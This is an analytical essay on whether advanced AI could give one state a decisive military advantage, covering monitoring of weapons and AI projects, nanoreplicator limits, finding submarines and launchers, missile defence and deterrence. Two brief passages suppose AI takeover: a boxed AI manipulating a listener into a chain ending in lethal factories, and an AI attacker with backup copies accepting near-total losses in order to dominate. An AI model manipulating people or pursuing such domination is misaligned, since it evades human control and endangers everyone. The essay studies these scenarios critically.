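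### Centrifuges and germs

This kind of inspection is often modelled on the search for nuclear weapons, because they need rare materials that leave traces. A cotton wipe can pick up particles of enriched uranium years after a plant handled the material. Western intelligence agencies found Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain, and exposed it in 2009, before it began operating.

Monitoring has also failed. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and revealed them only in 1993, after dismantling them. Inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 war found a large uranium enrichment programme that foreign intelligence had mostly missed. Heat would not have revealed a centrifuge plant, since one big enough to enrich uranium for a bomb a year can run on about 100 kilowatts, one ten-thousandth of the power a gigawatt datacentre uses.

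Biological weapons work is even harder to identify, because researchers use the same fermenters, freezers and gene-sequencing machines to make vaccines. The quantities can also be tiny, since pathogens multiply. The Soviet Union ran a secret germ-weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff after signing the treaty that banned it. Western governments learned how large it was only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and investigators took about seven years to name a suspect, a scientist at a US Army laboratory. He had worked with anthrax legitimately, so film of him at his bench might have shown nothing unusual.

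AI could improve on this by comparing orders for synthetic DNA, equipment purchases, staff movements and scientific papers across a whole country to find combinations that no human analyst would have time to look for. Companies that make DNA to order can also refuse dangerous sequences. Both measures depend on the group leaving records, and a careful group that already had samples and its own DNA synthesiser would leave fewer.

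### Getting there in time

Detecting an activity does not stop it. If a monitoring system used helicopters that fly at 250 kilometres an hour to get a team to any point on land within half an hour, each base would cover a circle 125 kilometres in radius. Covering the land without gaps would take about 3,700 bases, which a world government could afford. Drones that travel at 100 kilometres an hour and have to arrive within five minutes would need about 830,000 stations, and although a drone can film a building or smash a window, it can't search a laboratory.

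Half an hour may be too long anyway. Someone can copy a 100-gigabyte AI model out over an ordinary one-gigabit internet connection in 13 minutes, or open a vial in a second. To stop threats like these, the police have to arrive during the preparation, when the evidence is weakest.

Acting on weak evidence produces false alarms. Countries typically have about 300 police officers for every 100,000 people, which would be 25 million officers if that rate held worldwide. If a system wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, it would raise 830,000 false alarms, and assigning two officers to each for a day would occupy 7 percent of all police. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the false alarms would occupy two thirds of them. Robots could replace many of the officers, but innocent people's homes would still be raided.

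National borders limit enforcement more than the number of targets does. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. International inspectors knew both sites well, yet for months afterwards they could not verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which would fit in a few vehicles. Sabotage by computer does not require aircraft, but when the Stuxnet worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, it only delayed the country's nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and an attacker would have to be far more cautious with a state that could retaliate with them.

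The AI-risk researcher Alexey Turchin has proposed a way to prevent dangerous AI development across national borders. He assumes that nobody can make a superintelligence safe, so someone has to stop everyone from building one. In his plan, an intelligence service of a nuclear superpower would first use *narrow AI*, which excels at particular tasks but lacks general intelligence, to gain a decisive advantage over other states. It would then run a worldwide AI police force to prevent anyone from building more dangerous systems. Turchin calls the plan dangerous but realistic, and warns that carrying it out risks catastrophe and corruption.

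The plan's first step assumes most of what the police force is supposed to provide. Turchin argues that a state can't be sure it has a decisive advantage until it has uncovered its rivals' secrets, and he expects any such advantage to be temporary, perhaps a year at most. One way he suggests a state could gain the advantage is by learning where all the enemy's nuclear weapons are, which amounts to the launcher claim.

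### Machines that build copies of themselves

A force that could make more of itself on the spot would never run short of numbers. The extreme version, which nobody has built, is a microscopic robot that copies itself from whatever it finds. Writers on nanotechnology have mostly worried that such robots might escape control and consume all living things, a scenario known as "grey goo". Calculations about grey goo also bear on the rival-project claim, because a monitoring system would have to notice a hostile swarm and destroy it in time.

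Freitas (2000) tried to quantify the danger in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.) He estimated that the simplest such robot would contain about 70 million atoms and take at least about 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing slowed the robots down, one of them could turn the living world into robots and waste in about two hours. Wind would take about a month to spread them around the planet from one place, but an attacker could cut this to 40 minutes by releasing them in a million places.

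Heat is a much stronger limit. Freitas assumed that the robots give off 100 million joules for each kilogram they process, and put the mass of all living things at 5 × 10^15 kilograms:

- Total heat: 5 × 10^15 kg × 10^8 J/kg = 5 × 10^23 joules
- Extra heat the Earth radiates when 4 degrees warmer: about 10^16 watts
- Time: 5 × 10^23 J ÷ 10^16 W = 5 × 10^7 seconds, or 19 months

This rough calculation gives a result close to Freitas's own figure of about 20 months, though it leaves out greenhouse feedbacks and the slow response of the oceans. Robots that worked faster would heat the planet more and so be easier to notice. Freitas concluded that, in every scenario he examined, vigilant monitoring seemed to allow early detection and so a rapid defence.

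The programmer Hal Finney replied within weeks in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000). He welcomed Freitas's numbers but called the 20-month scenario absurd, because it applies only if the robots try to consume the whole living world without anyone noticing. People would notice the loss of New York long before the planet had warmed by four degrees. If the robots allowed more warming, they would take about seven months by Freitas's figures.

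Finney's better objection concerns efficiency. The time is proportional to the heat released per kilogram, and green plants already release only 38 million joules per kilogram. At 10 million joules, the seven months would become three weeks. Some nanotechnologists thought 0.1 million joules was possible in theory, which would reduce the time to a few hours.

The seven months also give less warning than they seem to. In that scenario the robots copy themselves at full speed until they weigh 50 million tonnes in total, when heat starts to slow them down. At Freitas's rate, a single robot could multiply to that weight in less than two hours. A monitoring system that relied on the planet's temperature would detect the swarm only when it was already enormous.

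Finney added that Freitas treated detection as the hard part and defence as comparatively easy. Freitas was optimistic about defence because defenders can prepare in advance, they can concentrate on attacking while the enemy also has to reproduce, and breaking a machine usually takes less effort than building one. But his most thorough defence involved about 10^21 tiny robots, enough to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. Finney pointed out that this defence sets some of the most advanced machines imaginable against attackers that use energy less efficiently than grass. The robots would need 10 gigawatts of power, which would be easy to supply, but nobody knows how to build even one of them.

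### Which rival projects could escape

The claim that a system could detect and stop *any* rival project is false for every technology now in sight, though part of it is already close to true. A watcher with good satellites and access to trade data can probably find a new gigawatt datacentre anywhere on Earth before it is finished. The watcher could force the owner to stop if the owner's country was friendly or weak, but a nuclear-armed state could refuse.

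Catching nearly all small projects, however, would take something like Bostrom's tags in every country. That is physically possible, and the computing might soon be affordable, but only a power that already controlled every country could make everyone wear a tag. The claim would become much more plausible for AI projects if the major powers agreed to register every advanced chip at the factory and admit each other's inspectors. But the monitoring would then depend on their consent, which any of them could withdraw.

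## Whether such a system would give a decisive strategic advantage

A state with the best monitoring system on Earth could still face a nuclear-armed rival that refused to obey it. Writers who expect AI to overcome such a rival usually rely on this argument:

1. A state with much better AI than its rivals will have much better sensors, forecasts and machines.
2. It can use them to take away the rivals' means of resistance, including their nuclear weapons.
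3. It can do this before the rivals adapt.
4. It can therefore dominate everyone else.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a well-known version of the argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the leader must be able to keep its position indefinitely. The argument therefore also depends on the leader being willing to use its advantage and able to turn military superiority into lasting obedience.

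Better AI would improve sensing and action, but unevenly. It can search images, write software and design machines far faster than people, but it can't make seawater transparent to radio waves, and it adds little to a forecast once errors in the starting measurements have grown to dominate the result. Some writers conclude from this limit on forecasting that even a vastly superior intelligence would gain little in a long struggle.

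### Long plans in an unpredictable world

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits what any intelligence can plan, because planning requires forecasting what each action will cause. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of an AI locked in a box. The AI says something that slightly changes the tone of voice its listener uses with the next person, which starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such stories ridiculous, because the chain would pass through something chaotic at some point, but grants that few people's worries about AI depend on them.

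How far a machine can outperform people depends on the task. Most children learn to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so no machine can do better. Chess allowed much better play than the best humans managed, and computers have achieved much of that improvement. Pinball allows little planning beyond a few bounces.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman apply a similar argument to strategy. They compare a company that has a human chief executive and AI engineers with one that AI runs entirely. They expect the AI engineers to be far better than human ones, but they doubt that the AI chief executive would have much of an advantage, because markets and politics are too unpredictable in the long run for extra intelligence to help. AI with long-term goals would also face people who had plenty of AI help with short-term tasks.

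Their evidence includes test scores from the Swedish army. Men who became doctors averaged 7.4, while mayors averaged 6.2 and members of parliament 6.4, although the politicians make longer-term decisions. Another explanation, suggested by AI Impacts, is that organisations may accept a lower score in a charismatic leader. But heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees averaged 5.8, and those with at least 250 averaged 6.7, so intelligence seems to matter more as the organisation grows. Differences among Swedish men are weak evidence about a machine far outside the human range.

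Even if Barak and Edelman are right, their argument is least reassuring about the danger that matters most to a nuclear-armed state, which is that an attacker could find its submarines. They accept that AI may become excellent at hacking, engineering and research, the skills an attacker would use to do this. An engineer can test a new detector on friendly submarines within weeks, without a ten-year forecast. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, include new ways to identify undersea vehicles among the problems whose answers are easy to check. They argue that AI can try an enormous number of unlikely ideas on such problems.

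Critics of the chaos argument reply that domination requires only a lead over rivals. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a short break in bad weather that German forecasters missed. Neither side could have predicted the weather a month ahead, but a lead of about a day helped the Allies surprise the defenders of Normandy.

A planner can also avoid relying on long forecasts. One reader told Heninger and Johnson that people would ask a superintelligence for "plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". Such plans allow for correction. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90 percent chance of working. If a single failure ruins it, the plan succeeds 12 percent of the time. If the planner can notice each failure and retry the step once, each step works 99 percent of the time and the whole plan 82 percent.

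Opponents can make corrections too. Another reader pointed out that a less intelligent opponent who reacts faster can cancel a small push before its effect builds up, and can make some decisions at random so that nobody can predict them.

Heninger and Johnson are right about plans that run for years without adjustment, although, as their critics rightly say, a sensible planner wouldn't use one. But adjusting a plan is hardest in a surprise attack on a nuclear arsenal, because a submarine the attacker misses may fire before the attacker can try again.

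### The case that AI could end nuclear retaliation

Hendrycks and colleagues make the broadest case for a decisive advantage. They describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, so showing that one proposed weapon would fail doesn't rule out the others, including some nobody has thought of yet. They compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison leaves out that the Spanish were also helped by many thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic, and that the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear-armed state, could not retaliate against Spain itself.

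*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives a more detailed argument. The attacker has to destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and fixed silos, and stop any missiles that survive. It also has to prevent *launch on warning*, in which the victim fires before the attacking warheads land, and its leaders have to overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that all this has been physically possible but too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware tenfold for the leading state, while its rivals' costs stayed the same.

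His evidence comes partly from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes on production and launches. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. A tenfold fall would also require production to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale expects some of this further reduction, because production includes a lot of office work and expensive components. For example, a device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000, though its physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

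Even a tenfold fall in cost might not be enough. Pimpale gives the example of a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. A defender who has to spend ten times as much as the attacker will lose the competition. Pimpale then imagines that AI cuts the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would bring it to $1 million, so the two sides would spend equally and the leader would have to win by being richer.

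Pimpale proposes finding submarines with large fleets of radar and lidar satellites, then following each submarine with underwater drones. Cheaper satellites would improve coverage, but cloud, murky water and faint wakes would still limit these methods. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) finds that physics still keeps the seas far from transparent despite advances in AI, much as Sanchez concluded. Pimpale's case is stronger for mobile launchers, which satellites can see whenever they are in the open.

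### Finding every weapon

The best-known case for the other side is an 80,000 Hours interview that Rodriguez recorded in November 2025 with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They agree that AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search for mobile launchers. But they think a defender can cheaply enlarge it again by hanging nets over roads, building decoys or driving the launchers faster. In their view, none of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. At sea, a defender can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy.

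The attacker's main difficulty is that it has to find everything. If it has an independent 99 percent chance of finding each of 100 launchers, its chance of finding them all is

0.99^100 = 0.37

so it has about a 63 percent chance of missing at least one. The table shows how accurate it would have to be to do much better.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Chance of missing at least one of 100 | Average number missed |
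|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 99.4 percent | 5 |
| 99 percent | 63 percent | 1 |
| 99.9 percent | 10 percent | 0.1 |
| 99.99 percent | 1 percent | 0.01 |

The attacker must also destroy the launchers it finds. If it finds each one 99 percent of the time and destroys 95 percent of those it finds, it will leave about six of the 100 on average, and its chance of destroying them all is about one in 500.

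The chances aren't independent, because one good hiding method or one software error can affect many launchers. In the extreme case, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding all 100 and a 1 percent chance of finding none. Complete success is then much more likely than in the table, but failure would be catastrophic. The attacker would also struggle to learn which case applied, since it can't rehearse a strike against a real arsenal. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

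Nuclear strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs complete success. Many academics hold that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the other 10 percent could still devastate the attacker's country. The American government has long favoured *damage limitation*, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who accepts that view might gain some bargaining power from an imperfect first strike. Better sensors can't settle the disagreement, because how much damage is unacceptable is a political judgement.

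The answer could also change if the attacker were an AI system rather than a government, because deterrence works only against an attacker that values what the defender can destroy. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that an AI with backup copies might accept the destruction of 99 percent of its own side if the rest could rebuild without opposition. Its author agreed that an attacker willing to bear heavy losses needs a much smaller lead.

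### Missile defence and command systems

An attacker with a good missile defence would not need to destroy every weapon. In the example with six surviving launchers, suppose each had one missile and the defence stopped each missile 90 percent of the time. The chance that nothing got through would rise from 0.2 percent to about 55 percent. This is the best argument for combining several imperfect methods, though few leaders would risk a city at those odds.

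A missed submarine would be much harder to defend against. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If a defence had a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead, it would have only a 13 percent chance of stopping all 200, and two would get through on average. Decoys would make interception harder, and they usually cost less than the interceptors they use up.

Stopping missiles soon after launch avoids most of the decoys but requires many interceptors, because those in orbit spend most of their time too far from the launch site. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit. Even at Pimpale's hypothetical price of $100,000 each, these would cost more than $160 million. A second missile launched from the same area at the same time would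 require roughly as many again. Missile defence also would not stop a state from delivering a nuclear weapon by long-range torpedo or smuggling one into a port.

An attacker could also target the networks that carry the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers this the hardest area to assess and the most plausible way for AI to make a difference. Outsiders know little about these networks, and some may contain flaws that AI could find. But the networks are among the best protected in the world and have many backups. The victim might also detect an intrusion before the attack and could then mistake it for the start of a nuclear war.

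Silencing the leaders may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that the weapons use old technology and aren't on a network, so nobody can hack them directly. An attack on command systems would therefore be most useful for delaying retaliation while the attacker searched for the remaining weapons.

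### Whether rivals adapt in time

The arguments so far depend on the defender having time to respond. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast the threatened states adapt. If the states adapt more slowly, an attack might work until they catch up. Something similar happened in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, though even then the United States could not have disarmed the Soviet Union.

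Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, worry that defences now take far too long to build. Work on the first of the newest American missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. A rival's breakthrough could make such a weapon obsolete before it entered service. The researchers recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery could defeat them all, but they admit this could start a destabilising arms race.

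The attacker would also need years to build its system. The American government estimates that its Golden Dome missile defence will take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous. Rivals would see thousands of interceptors going into orbit or millions of sensors going into the sea, and could begin building decoys. But they might not know about better software for analysing pictures that a state already collects, so the most credible surprise is a sudden improvement in finding mobile launchers. Submarines are safer because existing recordings may contain no trace of them.

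How long deterrence lasts also depends on the defender. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably couldn't disarm China, which could use its own AI industry to strengthen its defences. It says Russia is likely to be more vulnerable in the long run, despite its larger arsenal, because it has little AI of its own, and that the smaller nuclear powers are likely to be the easiest to disarm. These judgements aren't based on a calculation of how many weapons would survive, but they show why a lead over one country may not extend to all.

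*The Manhattan Trap* similarly concludes that the first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage only if the technology improved military power in a sudden leap. If the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own superintelligence and stay roughly level.

### From superiority to domination

A state that gained the ability to disarm its rivals would still have to decide to use it. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to moral and political restraint. American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise attack, and they didn't want another war. A different government might show less restraint, so this example gives only weak reassurance.

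Superior technology doesn't guarantee obedience either. The United States had far better weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. The American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries can't make the North give up its nuclear weapons. An army of loyal machines would remove some of the reasons for these failures, including voters' reluctance to see soldiers die, but it would help much less against an opponent that could still destroy the attacker's cities.

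The side ahead in AI might avoid a direct attack and make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers this possible but hard to control, because the point at which a government decides to fight can depend on its domestic politics or its leader's pride. AI could help the side making the demands estimate that point more accurately. But one mistake could bring nuclear retaliation, and if some human decisions are as chaotic as AI Impacts suspects, no amount of intelligence would remove the risk.

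A large AI lead could still change the balance of power without ending deterrence. Goldstein and Salib expect the leader to win more *proxy wars*, in which rival powers back opposing sides without fighting each other. They argue that a nuclear-armed state that lost the AI race would lose much of its influence abroad but could still defend its territory. This would give the winner a major advantage, but one well short of world domination.

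### When belief in the advantage leads to attack

The prospect of a decisive advantage can be dangerous even if no state ever gains one, because rivals who fear it may act to prevent it. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence implies this danger. If the first state to have superintelligence could dominate the others, they would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. They might hold back if they didn't know about the project or thought they could win the race themselves. Otherwise, a limited strike on datacentres might look safer than permanent defeat.

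*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple formula for when a nuclear first strike becomes worthwhile:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here V is the smallest prize that would justify the attack, π is the chance that the attack disarms the rival, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the loss from attacking whatever the outcome. Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10, in any units. The prize then has to be worth 1,020 if the attack has a 50 percent chance of success, but only about 20 if the chance is 99 percent.

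Leaders have to use their own estimate of π because nobody can test the attack in advance. If an AI system led them to raise that estimate from 50 to 99 percent, the required prize would fall about fiftyfold, even if the system had found no additional submarines. A rival who suspected this would have reason to strike first or to prepare its weapons to launch more quickly.

The same paper argues that a race to build AGI is less stable than a nuclear standoff, because the loser has no second strike and gains nothing by waiting. This conclusion follows from the paper's assumption that the winner achieves absolute domination. If the loser can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, it has much less reason to attack.

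Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could deter states from making aggressive bids for AI dominance. Under what they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, a state that makes such a bid can expect rivals to disable its project, perhaps by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing its datacentres. If they are right that sabotage is relatively easy, a leader is also less likely to finish before its rivals adapt, since rivals could slow the leader down as well as speed themselves up. The threat is weaker against a project that rivals can't find or that spreads its computing over many sites.

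The historical evidence on how governments respond to such fears is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it didn't attack. Fear can also raise the risk of war without anyone choosing to start one. Pimpale expects worried governments to build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning, well before anyone could carry out a disarming strike. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts such nuclear instability as a strong reason not to hurry AI development.

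These pressures would add to an arms race that has other causes. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. It attributes this mainly to the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal. In March, France announced plans to enlarge its arsenal.

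### The three claims, step by step

The table applies the same steps to the claims about weather, weapons and rival projects.

| Step | Steer the weather at will | Locate every missile submarine and mobile launcher | Detect and stop any rival project |
|---|---|---|---|
| State needed | Terabytes for a kilometre grid, plus small causes the grid leaves out | About 18 kilobytes for 3,000 positions | Kilobytes for large sites, but up to 80 terabytes a day to follow what everyone says |
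| Sensing | Good for large patterns, poor for gusts | Launchers visible only in the open, submarines usually only from a few kilometres | Good for large datacentres, poor for small laboratories |
| Forecast time | Days, and at most two or three weeks | Minutes to hours, until a strike arrives | Hours for a raid, months for a building site |
| Means of action | Small pushes, by machines that mostly don't exist | Simultaneous strikes on every weapon | Inspection, police, sabotage or war |
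| Rival's countermeasure | False readings or opposing pushes | Silence, tunnels, decoys and random movement | Smaller, scattered or secret projects, and nuclear threats |
| Binding limit | Forecast errors grow as fast as the effects of a push | One missed weapon can be enough for retaliation | Small projects look ordinary, and nuclear-armed states can refuse entry |

Locating every submarine and launcher would contribute most to a decisive advantage, but the system's owner would still have to destroy them all and deal with the silos and bombers. A state that could steer hurricanes could do terrible damage, but its victims could still retaliate. Detecting every rival project would be decisive only if the owner could also stop the projects in nuclear-armed states, which again raises the problem of finding those states' weapons.

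### Signs of a bad argument

Judging whether AI would give a decisive advantage requires a detection range or a failure rate, and an estimate of how many weapons would survive. Many bad arguments on this subject treat a capability as a certainty. AI can help a sonar operator recognise faint sounds, but that doesn't mean it will find every submarine, and the table of 100 launchers shows how much depends on the difference between 99 and 99.99 percent.

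Other arguments assume that the attacker has the technology of 2040 while the defender still has today's submarines. In a fair comparison, the defender could also buy decoys, change its routes and use AI. A fair comparison would also account for how long the attacker would take to build its sensors and interceptors, and whether anyone would notice the work.

Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake is to underestimate how much AI could change, and the next most common is to imagine "arbitrarily powerful, even godlike, AIs". Sceptics make the first mistake when they treat today's prices as physical limits. A million underwater sensors may be too expensive now and cheap in twenty years, but a submarine's magnetic field will still weaken with the cube of distance.

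Unpredictability does not make every long project impossible, though sceptics can also misuse chaos to argue that it does. Astronauts landed on the Moon partly because controllers kept measuring the spacecraft's position and correcting its course.
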